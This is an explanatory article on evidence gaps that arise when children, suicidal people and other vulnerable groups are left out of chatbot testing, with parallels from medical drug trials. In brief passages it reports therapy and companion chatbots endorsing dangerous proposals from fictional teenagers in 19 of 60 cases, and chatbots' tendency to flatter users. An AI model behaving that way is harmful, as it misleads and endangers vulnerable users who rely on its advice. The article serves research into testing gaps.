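# Evidence gaps created by keeping vulnerable groups out of AI testing

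## What protective exclusion is and what it leaves unknown

Protective exclusion means keeping a group out of research or testing to shield its members from harm. In artificial intelligence, the issue comes up mostly with chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language. Developers and outside researchers often leave children, people in a mental health crisis and others whom a bad answer could hurt most out of their tests of these systems. Those people still use the released product, but how the model responds to them and how it affects them can go unmeasured.

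Protective exclusion has a longer history in medicine than in AI testing. Researchers kept children, women and suicidal patients out of many drug trials for their own safety, and doctors went on treating these groups without the evidence those trials would have provided. When the World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki, its code of ethics for medical research, critics told the drafters that exclusion by default had left "enormous gaps in medical knowledge", according to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*.

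### Who counts as a vulnerable user

A vulnerable user is someone more likely than most to come to harm, or less able to protect their own interests, because of age, illness, crisis or circumstance. The idea comes from research ethics. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) traces vulnerability to two sources in its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016). A person may be unable to protect their own interests, or may live in circumstances, "temporary or permanent", that make other people less watchful on their behalf. CIOMS had study participants in mind, who, unlike chatbot users, have a consent form and a researcher to call.

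The groups that matter most for chatbots are minors, people in suicidal or psychotic crisis, people with eating disorders, and older people with cognitive decline. Their risks differ. A chatbot that agrees too readily may reinforce a delusion, while diet advice that suits most adults can harm someone with anorexia. A person with dementia may not notice that an answer is wrong.

Some critics object to lists like this one. *Chasing 'vulnerability' across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* describes the traditional practice of labelling whole groups as vulnerable, and the complaint that this stereotypes people and ignores the differences between them. CIOMS tries to avoid the practice for that reason. A rival account treats vulnerability as a set of layers that depend on context. A person may then stop being vulnerable in a given way once the context changes, as *Ethical challenges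 in global health-related stigma research* explains.

How vulnerable a chatbot user is can depend on their current state and what they ask about, not only on their demographic group. An engineer who asks for help with code in March may be suicidal in June, on the same account. A tester who recruits by age and sex can include that engineer and still miss how the chatbot responds when the engineer is suicidal. A healthy 16-year-old with a question about quadratic equations, by contrast, needs relatively little protection.

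Vulnerability can also be defined too broadly. *The Myth of the "Normal User"* estimates that about 70% of users fall into at least one vulnerable category on any given day. The essay describes its percentages as educated guesses, and its categories include loneliness, job loss and neurodivergence. It is right that vulnerable moments are common, but a category that covers most people doesn't help much in deciding whom to test.

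### How a group goes missing

The most familiar way to exclude vulnerable people is through a study's own entry criteria. A researcher writes "adults only" or "no current suicidal thoughts" into the plan, and an ethics committee approves it. *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research* calls this approach "exclusive protection", in which researchers leave vulnerable people out from the start and must justify any exception. The motive is decent. *Research involving adults lacking capacity to consent* quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in the 1960s that medicine should not ask the afflicted to carry extra burden and risk. But the same article blames "misguided paternalism" for the frequent exclusion of people who cannot consent for themselves, including many older people with advanced cognitive decline.

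Terms of service can similarly restrict children's access to commercial products. Mock and Parham (2026) note in *Child AI Safety* that Anthropic restricts its Claude.ai service to adults and that Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, has removed open-ended chat for users under 18. Such a rule may well protect children, but it also gives a developer a reason to assume that its tests need not cover them. That assumption is sound only if the rule keeps children out.

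A minimum age doesn't reliably keep children out. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) analyzed 4,172 self-introductions on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat platform. Of the people who gave an age, 2,088 said they were 13 to 17 and 700 said they were adults. Another 22 said they were under 13, although the platform's minimum age was 13. These ages are unverified and come from unusually keen users, so they are weak evidence about the user base as a whole, but they do show that some barred children join and disclose their age.

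A child who registers with a false birth date appears in the company's records as an adult. OpenAI uses software to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers registered ChatGPT accounts as adults and then told the chatbot that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version over many days of testing.

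Researchers also exclude groups when they clean or restrict their data, often to protect privacy. "How People Use ChatGPT", a study by OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming, drew on 1.58 million messages from May 2024 to July 2025, and *What ChatGPT Users Want* specifies that all came from logged-in users over 18. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the analysis excluded minors. He was also surprised by how much young people used ChatGPT. Users aged 18 to 25, the group just above the cut-off, sent nearly half of the messages.

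Privacy rules can hide which groups users belong to, even when their conversations stay in the data. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI ran automated classifiers over conversations without human review and did not connect the results to other information about the users. This respects users' privacy but doesn't protect them from bad answers. It also prevents anyone from using account details to compare, say, teenagers with adults.

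Finally, a group can be missing because nobody thought of it. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to score their models. The default subject was a "standard adult", and questions about children or people over 65 made up less than 11% of the total. Leaving these groups out of a benchmark protects nobody, because no patients take part, and the gap is easy to fix by writing more questions. Entry criteria for studies with live participants are a harder case, because the people admitted may face real risk.

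### The excluded groups use chatbots anyway

For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationally. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counseling from a mental health professional, according to RAND's summary of its survey, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

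RAND's previous survey had put the figure at 13.1%. RAND says the rise happened over a year, but Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* dates the earlier fieldwork to February and March 2025, so the rise took closer to nine months.

The 19.2% figure combines minors with young adults, and the odds of use were 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14. RAND also counted advice sought when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which are common feelings in adolescence. Still, young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot, compared with the rest. Of those who had sought such advice from a chatbot, 63% had told no one about it, so a parent or doctor would be unlikely to catch a bad answer.

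Common Sense Media, the children's media organization behind the Youth AI Safety Institute, went younger. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. The headline figure is that 86% use AI, but that includes the automatic summaries at the top of search results. For chatbots alone the results were:

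| Age | Have used an AI chatbot |
|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 58% |
| 13 to 15 | 71% |
| 16 to 17 | 77% |
| All, 9 to 17 | 67% |

Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) gives a similar figure, 64%, from a separate survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17.

Most children aged 9 to 12, the youngest group in the table, have used a kind of product whose best-known example, ChatGPT, has no version meant for them. OpenAI designed its teen version for ages 13 to 17. About 1% of the young AI users named Claude as the tool they use most. That is roughly ten children in the sample, too few for a reliable estimate, but if Anthropic's rules were followed, there would be none.

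Among the children who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or a little under a third of all the children surveyed. SSRS could reach children only through their parents, so these figures leave out children whose parents refused. Neither survey gives a figure for young people with eating disorders or in suicidal crisis.

### Evidence about responses and evidence about effects

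Two kinds of evidence about these users are missing, and the ethical risks of gathering them differ greatly. Evidence about responses shows what a model says or does when a given kind of user addresses it. Evidence about effects shows what happens to the person afterwards, such as whether they seek help, become more distressed or come to depend on the chatbot.

Adults can gather evidence about how chatbots respond to children without involving any children. Testers who told ChatGPT they were 13 learned which version of the product a child who gave that age would get. Mock and Parham cite another example, in which researchers presented dangerous or unwise proposals from fictional teenagers to ten therapy and companion chatbots. The chatbots endorsed the proposal in 19 of 60 cases, a worrying result obtained without putting any teenager at risk.

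A tester posing as a child has to imitate one well. A chatbot's behavior can depend on far more than the last message. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT alerted parents only when an account had weeks of sensitive conversations behind it, so a tester with a new account would have reported the opposite result from a tester whose account had that history. The tester also has to know how a frightened 14-year-old writes. If the script is wrong, the test accurately shows how the chatbot responds, but in a conversation that no such child would have.

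Even a good script cannot show how a chatbot affects people. Studying effects requires real people, and asking them what they think is only a start. In the RAND survey, 92% of those who had sought advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful, but RAND warns that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. AI use might make children lonely, or lonely children might turn to AI. Common Sense Media says a single survey cannot settle which, and reading more transcripts would not settle it either. Researchers would have to follow children over time or compare groups who use chatbots differently.

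Developers can test how a chatbot responds to vulnerable users without involving those users, because a tester gets replies from the same model a child would use. Drug trials have no equivalent. Pharmacologists can first try a compound on cells or rats, but a child may react very differently. The ethical argument for keeping vulnerable people out of trials therefore applies to only part of the evidence gap in AI testing. It can explain why a developer has no data on what happened to suicidal teenagers after they used its product, but not why the developer does not know how its model answers them.

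### What an average can hide

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's conversations come from one vulnerable group. The model fails in 20% of those conversations, by whatever standard the testers have set, and in 1% of all the others. These numbers are invented for illustration. The true overall failure rate is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the conversations:

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1% = 0.40% + 0.98% = 1.38%

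In a million conversations, that makes 13,800 failures. The group has 2% of the conversations but 4,000 of the failures, or 29%.

Now leave the group out of the test. The result is 1%, and it would be 1% whatever happened inside the group:

| Failure rate inside the group | True overall rate | Group's share of all failures | Result of a test without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98% | 0% | 1% |
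| 1% | 1.00% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 1.38% | 29% | 1% |
| 100% | 2.98% | 67% | 1% |

The test can establish only that the overall rate lies between 0.98% and 2.98%, and it establishes nothing about the group itself. Testing ten million more conversations with other users would measure their 1% rate to several decimal places but leave the range as wide as before, because its width equals the group's share of conversations. If the group accounted for 20% of conversations, the overall rate could be anything from 0.8% to 20.8%.

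That share is often uncertain too. The large study of ChatGPT messages excluded minors, so it cannot be used to estimate their share. For people in suicidal crisis, the closest figure is OpenAI's own estimate of how many weekly users show signs of suicidal intent.

Testers have to include far more of the group than its share of real use, and report its results separately. A test of 1,000 conversations that mirrored real use would contain only 20 from the group. If the model failed in four of them, the true failure rate within the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%, and the overall failure rate of 1.38% would look much like 1% to anyone skimming the results.

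This arithmetic does not show that models treat vulnerable users worse. Rajkomar and colleagues likewise claim only that evidence is missing from their benchmarks, not that performance is poor. A developer who cannot or will not test the group can narrow the range only by extrapolation, which means applying results from a tested group to an untested one on stated grounds for thinking that the two respond alike. If the developer had good grounds for believing that the group's failure rate lay between 0.5% and 5%, it could put the overall rate between 0.99% and 1.08%, though the reliability of that estimate would depend on how good the grounds were.

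## What medicine learned from leaving people out of trials

Medicine's habit of leaving children, women and suicidal patients out of drug trials grew partly out of real abuses.

### How protection turned into exclusion

In the 1950s Saul Krugman, a pediatrician at New York University, began studying hepatitis at Willowbrook State School, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities. Hepatitis was common there because the buildings were filthy and overcrowded. Krugman's team deliberately infected some children. The research contributed to later vaccines, but the children had no real way to refuse. The research ended after a public outcry.

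Willowbrook was not an isolated case. Hulverscheidt (2024), in *Alte und neue Perspektivierungen auf die Arzneimittelforschung*, reviews histories of drug testing in German and Swiss institutions between 1940 and 1980, many of which are about children. According to *Model Based Evaluation of Hypersensitivity Adverse Drug Reactions to Antimicrobial Agents*, researchers had long found children convenient because they seemed easy to control, and doctors in Philadelphia tried the smallpox vaccine on 48 of them in 1802.

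Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness around 1960, caused severe limb malformations in thousands of babies. *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients* recounts that the disaster led to a 1962 US law, after which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved drugs only on evidence from clinical studies. The disaster also made companies and regulators wary of testing drugs on anyone who might be pregnant, even though most of the harm came from ordinary use of a drug that nobody had properly tested in pregnancy.

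The 1962 law had a perverse result for children. Labels now had to reflect what trials had shown, so manufacturers added disclaimers saying they had not tested the medicine in children, according to *A New Ethical Challenge for Institutional Review Boards (IRBs)/Ethics Committees (ECs)*. *Rational Use of Medicine in Children* attributes the disclaimers to company lawyers, who feared lawsuits after antibiotics poisoned premature babies in the 1950s. In 1968 the pediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans".

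Disclaimers did not stop doctors from prescribing. American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug to patients its label doesn't cover, a practice called off-label use. *Current Status of Pediatric Labeling in China and the near Future Efforts* cites two surveys of US drug labels, in which 22% had adequate information about children in 1975 and 41% in 2009. Because the surveys covered labels rather than prescriptions, they don't show how often children receive drugs off-label. But more than half of labels still lacked adequate information about children in 2009, and doctors often had little other information to guide them.

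In 1977 the FDA issued a guideline that excluded women who could become pregnant, whether or not they planned to, from the earliest drug trials, with an exception for life-threatening illness. Between then and 1993, when the FDA reversed the guideline, researchers often chose doses using data from men.

### Antidepressants in children

Since 1997, US law has given companies six extra months of protection from competitors if they carry out pediatric studies requested by the FDA. Most of the pediatric antidepressant trials that the FDA later examined date from the late 1990s. Given the timing, the reward seems to have encouraged at least some of these trials, although companies might have run others anyway.

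Running more trials did not guarantee good evidence. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) cites a review by the psychiatrist John Walkup, who described the industry's trials as hastily arranged and their raters as poorly trained. Companies also left many of the results unpublished, so for several years doctors saw more favorable evidence than regulators did.

In June 2003 GlaxoSmithKline reported to the FDA that its drug paroxetine might increase suicidal events in young patients. *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006) describes how the FDA then asked the makers of eight other antidepressants to search their own trials. The search produced 427 reports of possible suicidal events, and ten specialists assembled by Columbia University classified them without knowing which patients had taken a drug and which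 a placebo. The FDA then pooled 24 trials, lasting 4 to 16 weeks, with 4,582 patients in all.

Across the trials, 61 of 2,414 patients on an antidepressant (2.5%) had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 26 of 2,073 on placebo (1.3%). Weighting the trials by size and number of events gave a risk ratio of 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* gives the most commonly quoted figures, 4% on the drug and 2% on placebo. These roughly match the 3.5% and 1.5% in a broader count by Hammad and colleagues, which also includes self-injury of unclear intent and poorly documented injuries. On either count, the drug about doubled the risk and caused such an event in one to three more patients in every hundred.

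There were reasons for doubt. Only one trial reached statistical significance on its own, the publicly funded Treatment for Adolescents With Depression Study (TADS), in which 9 of 109 patients on fluoxetine had an event, against 2 of 112 on placebo. The depression questionnaires used in 17 of the trials showed no increase in suicidal thoughts. Hammad and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires may have missed events between visits because clinicians gave them at fixed times. They also say an antidepressant might make a withdrawn teenager more talkative, and therefore more likely to report existing suicidal thoughts.

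None of the 2,414 patients in the 24 trials died by suicide, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 800.

Most of the trials also excluded young people who were actively suicidal, according to Spielmans and colleagues. The practice has continued. Hudson, Read-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How the risk of suicide and non-suicidal self-injury is assessed*, reviewed 89 randomized trials of treatments for youth depression and found that 49 (55%) excluded participants for risk of suicide or self-harm. TADS was one of the 49, although it turned away fewer than 1% of applicants for that reason. More than half of the 49 did not report how many young people they had excluded, so readers cannot tell how much the rule mattered.

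Randomization makes the comparison fair for the young people who took part, but it does not show whether the drugs double the risk for a 15-year-old in acute crisis, or how much they help. Even outside that group, the risk should be weighed against the benefits. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* cites a larger analysis in which one extra patient had suicidal thoughts or made an attempt for every 143 treated, and one extra patient benefited for every eight.

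In September 2004 the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, according to The Hospitalist's *Clinical perspective on pediatric depression*. The FDA hoped that doctors would watch young patients more closely. Critics soon argued that doctors and parents were avoiding treatment instead.

The best case that the warning did harm comes from *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024). The review included 11 of the 34 studies it found, those whose designs met its standards for reducing bias. Several showed that mental health care for young people fell after the warnings. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the review used as a proxy for suicide attempts, then rose markedly, as did suicide deaths. Only one study measured whether doctors monitored patients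 more closely, and it found no evidence that they did.

Spielmans and colleagues had already criticized much of the earlier evidence. In one prominent study, antidepressant prescribing changed by less than one percentage point, which seems too little to explain a rise in suicide attempts. Another study attributed the entire 2004 increase in youth suicides to the warning, although the warning came only in October. But doctors may have reacted to advisories the FDA had issued since 2003, which weakens this second objection. Still, comparing the years before and after a warning cannot rule out the effects of other changes. In a commentary also titled *Duty to Warn*, Goodman and Storch (2020) praise the defense of the warning but note that its evidence, too, is mostly correlational. Goodman had chaired the FDA's advisory committee.

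The evidence that antidepressants increased reported suicidal thoughts and behavior in randomized trials is stronger than the evidence that the warning caused deaths. Neither shows the drugs' net effect on the patients most at risk. The debate was still going in October 2026. MHRA (2026), Britain's medicines regulator, announced a new boxed warning about suicidal thoughts for antidepressant leaflets. Six days later Pies (2026), writing with George Dawson in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, concluded that the drugs protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicide in young people.

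### Dolutegravir in pregnancy

Dolutegravir became the recommended HIV treatment because of its advantages over older drugs. Like most new drugs, it came into use with little evidence about women who conceived while taking it. The concern was neural tube defects, serious malformations of the brain or spine that arise in the first weeks of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant.

The evidence came from Botswana, where midwives examined every baby, live or stillborn, at eight government hospitals from 2014, and at 18 by 2019 (Zash, Holmes and colleagues, 2019, *Neural tube defects by antiretroviral and HIV exposure in the Tsepamo Study*). If the mother agreed, research assistants photographed major abnormalities, and an expert reviewed the photographs without knowing which drugs the mother had taken. The study recorded what happened to women whose doctors had already prescribed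 dolutegravir, rather than giving anyone the drug.

In 2018 the researchers reported neural tube defects in 4 of 426 babies whose mothers were taking dolutegravir around conception. Among mothers on other HIV drugs there were 14 in 11,173, according to Moorhouse, Carmona and colleagues (2018), in *Southern African HIV Clinicians Society Guidance on the use of dolutegravir*. That was roughly a sevenfold difference. *Dolutegravir in pregnant mice is associated with increased rates of fetal defects* lists the estimates as they changed:

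| Year of report | Defects after conception on dolutegravir | Defects after conception on other HIV drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.94% | 0.12% |
| 2019 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2020 | 0.19% | 0.11% |

By 2022 the Tsepamo study covered about 70% of Botswana's births. *Update on neural tube defects with antiretroviral exposure in the Tsepamo Study* (Zash, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) called the yearly updates "increasingly reassuring".

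The first estimate was high largely by chance. At the 2020 rate, 426 births would produce fewer than one case on average, and only about one sample of that size in a hundred would have four or more. The original 95% confidence interval, 0.37% to 2.4%, did not include the 2020 rate.

Caution was reasonable when almost 1 baby in 100 seemed to be affected. But regulators' response to the signal limited which drugs women of childbearing age could choose, and the signal also affected later research. *AntiRetroviral Therapy In Second-line*, the protocol for a dolutegravir trial, required women who could become pregnant to use reliable contraception for 48 weeks, even though it cited an estimated risk that had already fallen to 2 in 1,000. The investigators withdrew anyone who conceived but continued to follow her pregnancy.

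Including pregnant women in the original drug trials would not have settled the question. To distinguish a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% with reasonable confidence, researchers would need more than 23,000 births in each group. Even the international pregnancy registry had only 248 exposures around conception in 2019, with one neural tube defect, according to *Current perspectives on paediatric HIV management*. Only systematic records of ordinary care covered enough births, and they were useful because the researchers kept collecting them after the first warning.

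### Suicidal adults

Depressed people often think about suicide, yet researchers frequently keep suicidal patients out of antidepressant trials. Mark Zimmerman's team at Brown University reviewed the entry criteria of 31 antidepressant trials published from 1994 to 1998 and found that many excluded patients at risk of suicide (Brown University, 2001). The team then applied common entry criteria to its own outpatients.

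Zimmerman, Mattia and Posternak report in *Are Subjects in Pharmacological Treatment Trials of Depression Representative of Patients* that 41 of 346 depressed patients who came for treatment (12%) would have qualified for a drug trial. Fifty-three would have been excluded because they had bipolar or psychotic depression. Of the other 293, 252 (86%) would have been excluded for reasons that included suicidal thoughts, anxiety disorders, drug or alcohol problems, and depression too mild to qualify.

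Antidepressant trials seem to have become more likely to exclude suicidal people. Iltis, McCall and Deria (2020), in *Suicidality, Depression, and the FDA*, looked for publications of the trials behind 14 antidepressants approved between 1991 and 2013. For drugs approved before 2000, 9 of 36 publications reported excluding suicidal people and one reported including them. For the later drugs, 24 of 28 reported excluding them and none reported including them. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, since most of the earlier publications did not mention suicidality.

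Khan, Fahl Mar and colleagues (2018), in *Decreased suicide rates in recent antidepressant clinical trials*, examined the same 14 drug programs, with 40,857 patients, and found fewer suicides and attempts in the newer trials. The rates fell on placebo as well as on the drugs, which suggests that better treatments were not the reason. Khan and colleagues suspected that investigators had become better at screening out suicidal people.

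Trial results don't always apply to the kinds of patients who were left out. Iltis and colleagues give the example of prazosin, which reduced nightmares in some studies of people with post-traumatic stress disorder but not in a small trial with suicidal patients. Sponsors exclude suicidal people partly because they fear liability and partly because a more varied group makes a drug's benefit harder to detect. Some also assume that these patients won't follow the treatment plan, but in a trial of sleep medication for people with suicidal thoughts, participants took 88% of the study drug and completed 90% of their visits.

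The International Suicide Prevention Trial (InterSePT) instead enrolled 980 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder because they were at high risk of suicide, and randomly assigned them to clozapine or olanzapine. Every participant received an active treatment rather than a placebo. Clozapine normally requires frequent blood tests, and the extra contact with staff could itself protect patients, so the trial gave both groups the same schedule of visits.

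Thirty-four patients on clozapine attempted suicide, compared with 55 on olanzapine, according to *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides*. *Do Atypical Antipsychotics Have Antisuicidal Effects?* reports a hazard ratio of 0.76 for suicidal behavior, meaning that it occurred about three-quarters as often on clozapine as on olanzapine. The 95% confidence interval, 0.58 to 0.97, narrowly excludes 1, which would mean no difference. Eight participants died by suicide, too few to show a difference between the drugs. Clozapine is now the only medicine the FDA has approved for reducing suicidal behavior, and the approval covers only schizophrenia, according to *Animal models to improve our understanding and treatment of suicidal behavior*.

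Later records support the result on deaths, but they are weaker evidence. *Anti-Suicidal Effects of Lithium, Ketamine, and Clozapine* cites cohorts of 61,889 patients in Finland and 29,823 in Sweden, in which suicide risk on clozapine was about a third lower. Doctors chose which patients in those cohorts received clozapine, so these patients may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

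InterSePT shows that suicidal people can be studied, though not every such study is acceptable. Iltis and colleagues recommend a plan for responding to suicidal intent, independent safety monitoring and stopping rules set in advance. They accept that an outpatient study must exclude people who need to be in the hospital. They also point out that good safeguards give participants more attention than ordinary patients receive, which makes the results less representative and can prevent some of the events the researchers need to count.

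### Rewards, duties and reasons

Congress tried two remedies for the shortage of pediatric evidence. The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002 renewed a reward introduced in 1997, which gave companies six more months of market exclusivity for studying their drugs in children. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 allowed the FDA to require studies. The reward attracts companies whose drugs still earn a lot, while a requirement can also cover drugs for which six more months of exclusivity would not pay for the trial.

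The share of adequately labeled drugs rose from 22% to 41% over a period that includes both laws but also the two decades before either existed, so the laws cannot account for all of the increase. Older drugs are the medicines that children take most often, but *Model Based Evaluation of Hypersensitivity Adverse Drug Reactions to Antimicrobial Agents* notes that they have largely missed these improvements. An extension gives a manufacturer little incentive once competitors sell cheap copies of its drug.

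*Rational Use of Medicine in Children* objects to the laws themselves. It argues that the FDA's 1979 definition of a child, which runs to age 16, is administrative rather than biological. A physically mature 16-year-old may process a drug much as an adult does, so a separate trial may expose teenagers to research for little gain. The objection is persuasive for dosing but much less so for antidepressants, where separate pediatric trials found a risk that earlier pooled trials in adults had not shown.

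A third remedy is to require researchers to justify leaving a group out. In 1993 Congress required the inclusion of women and minorities in research funded by the National Institutes of Health. The FDA was less strict about suicidal patients in its 2018 draft guidance. It stated that people with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior "need not be systematically excluded" and asked sponsors to explain restrictive criteria.

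Asking investigators to justify exclusions has not been enough. Hudson and colleagues found that few of the youth depression trials explained theirs. In trials of talking therapy for anxious children, the share that excluded children with suicidal thoughts rose from 31.8% in 2000–2009 to 85.7% in 2020–2024, according to *How Many Anxious Kids in Community Mental Health Would Be Eligible*. The rise is only borderline significant, but there is no sign of a decline. An investigator who excludes a suicidal teenager avoids the risk of a death in the trial, while the missing evidence harms patients the investigator will never meet.

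### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison between medicine and AI is closest when people use a product that was not tested on people like them. Doctors prescribed antidepressants to suicidal patients even though the trials had excluded them, and suicidal people write to chatbots whether or not developers have tested for them. The chatbot user is worse off in one respect, because a doctor who prescribes off-label can see the patient again and change the treatment. A teenager who asks a chatbot for advice may tell nobody, and most of those in the RAND survey had told nobody.

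This also holds for effects on people. The FDA needed 4,582 patients to find 89 with suicidal thoughts or behavior, and a developer studying equally rare outcomes would need similar numbers. The choice of measure matters just as much, because questionnaires at scheduled visits missed the increase that appeared in adverse event reports. A monthly wellbeing survey of chatbot users could miss a crisis in the same way. Developers could also make the opposite mistake and take chance for harm. If they found four bad outcomes among 426 users, as Tsepamo did among its patients, the result might be due to chance.

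The comparison with medicine is weaker for a model's replies, because testers can inspect them without a patient. By contrast, a study of dolutegravir in pregnant mice found that it increased fetal defects at doses equivalent to those used in human treatment but not at higher doses, which left the risk to women uncertain.

Models also change every few months. Dolutegravir was the same molecule in 2022 as in 2018, so four more years of data could correct the first estimate. A four-year study of a chatbot would describe a product that its developer had replaced several times. Researchers can rerun a test of responses on each new version, but they cannot repeat a long study of effects that often. A long study will stay useful only if it also records what the chatbot did, such as whether it encouraged people to seek help, so that others can check whether the next version still does it.

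Rapid change in AI models also has an advantage. When the FDA found a problem with antidepressants, it could not alter the drugs, and the unintended effects of its warning are still disputed. A developer that finds its model answering suicidal teenagers badly can change how it answers. It then has to test the changed model on the same kinds of conversation, because a fix that makes the model refuse more often might also drive away teenagers who would have accepted help.

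## Counts of who is missing from AI tests and chatbot trials

The easiest way to find out who is missing from a test is to count who appears in it. Researchers have done this for public sets of health questions and for trials of digital therapy. This is harder to do for developers' private tests, because outsiders see only what each company publishes.

### Public health benchmarks

Rajkomar and colleagues, all at Apple, began with 20,034 questions from six public benchmarks. They removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707 from consumers. Two of the benchmarks contain short questions of the kind people type into a search engine, and a third contains long posts from a medical forum. The fourth, OpenAI's HealthBench, contains simulated exchanges between users and a chatbot. The other two contain questions about synthetic sleep and fitness records, like those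 a smartwatch might produce.

The team labeled each question in 16 fields, using simple rules for the sleep and fitness questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the rest. Some fields covered context, such as the patient's age group and whether the question was a single message or part of a longer conversation. Others covered the medical topic and what the person wanted to know.

As a check, a second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, labeled HealthBench independently. The two models agreed on 90% of labels overall and on 98.6% of age groups. Two physicians also reviewed 80 questions without knowing which model had produced the labels, and judged 97% of the labels reasonable. These results are good overall but are weak evidence that the suicide and self-harm labels are accurate, because such questions are so rare that a sample of 80 might include none. The totals also count only explicit mentions,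 so they may miss people who hinted at suicide without naming it.

Questions about children made up 6.4% of the total (1,190) and questions about people over 65 made up 4.6% (861). Rajkomar and colleagues contrast this with visits to doctors' offices in the United States, where people aged 65 and over make 550 visits per 100 people each year, against 173 for those aged 18 to 44. Office visits are an imperfect comparison for chatbots, whose users are often young, but a benchmark matched to chatbot users would need more questions from teenagers.

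Even the 6.4% probably overstates how well the benchmarks cover children who use chatbots. The age label depends on cues in the question, so a parent's question about a toddler's fever counts as pediatric, while a question from a 15-year-old who doesn't mention her age looks like an adult's.

Questions about suicidal thoughts and self-harm were much rarer, and most came from the medical forum:

| Type of benchmark | Questions before exclusions | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm |
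|---|---|---|---|
| Search-engine questions | 6,664 | 2 | 0 |
| Medical forum posts | 5,099 | 62 | 31 |
| Simulated dialogue and wearable data | 8,271 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 20,034 | 73 | 36 |

The bottom group is the newest and most closely matches how people use chatbots. Nearly 3,300 of its questions concern sleep and fitness data. The team discarded the medical-condition labels for those questions after its rules wrongly tagged every fitness case with obesity. The nine questions about suicidal thoughts therefore come from HealthBench.

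Some of the nine may be single messages rather than conversations. Across the six benchmarks, 91.9% of questions were single messages, and only about 1,500 were longer exchanges. HealthBench supplied at least 3,673 of the consumer questions, so more than half of its questions must have been single messages. Rajkomar and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks effectively do not test whether chatbots can calm a crisis in conversation.

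Nine questions are also too few for a reliable estimate. A model that answered all nine well could still plausibly fail on more than a quarter of similar questions.

These counts can show that evidence is missing from a particular place, but not that anyone has been harmed. As Rajkomar and colleagues stress, the counts also do not show that models perform worse for these groups. A model might answer suicidal people very well even though no public benchmark tests this properly, and its developer might have a large private test.

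They do argue that high scores on mostly low-risk questions provide "no assurance" about how a model would respond to a suicidal adolescent. That is slightly too strong, because a model that reads adults' messages accurately has a skill it would also need with a teenager. The scores are still only weak evidence, since responding well to a crisis also takes skills that a question about vitamins doesn't test.

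Their remedy comes from medicine. CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomized trials, asks researchers to state who took part, so that readers can judge how far the results apply. It doesn't ask them to prove that the people they left out would have fared worse. Rajkomar and colleagues want every health benchmark to carry a similar "query profile" with five parts:

- the medical topics it covers
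- what the people asking want
- how much context they give
- how urgent or risky their cases are
- whether the questions include data such as lab results

The team has released free software that produces the profile, so the cost to a developer would be small. Age is not one of the five headings, although it was one of the 16 fields, so a benchmark could apparently meet the standard without disclosing how many of its questions concern children.

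### Trials of digital therapy

Even in medicine, a reporting standard doesn't guarantee full reports. Fewer than half of the youth depression trials that excluded participants for risk of suicide or self-harm said how many they excluded. Among the 23 that did, Hudson and colleagues found that five had turned nobody away for this reason and four had turned away more than 10% of young people, with a maximum of 37%. The presence of such a rule is therefore little guide to how many people are missing from a trial.

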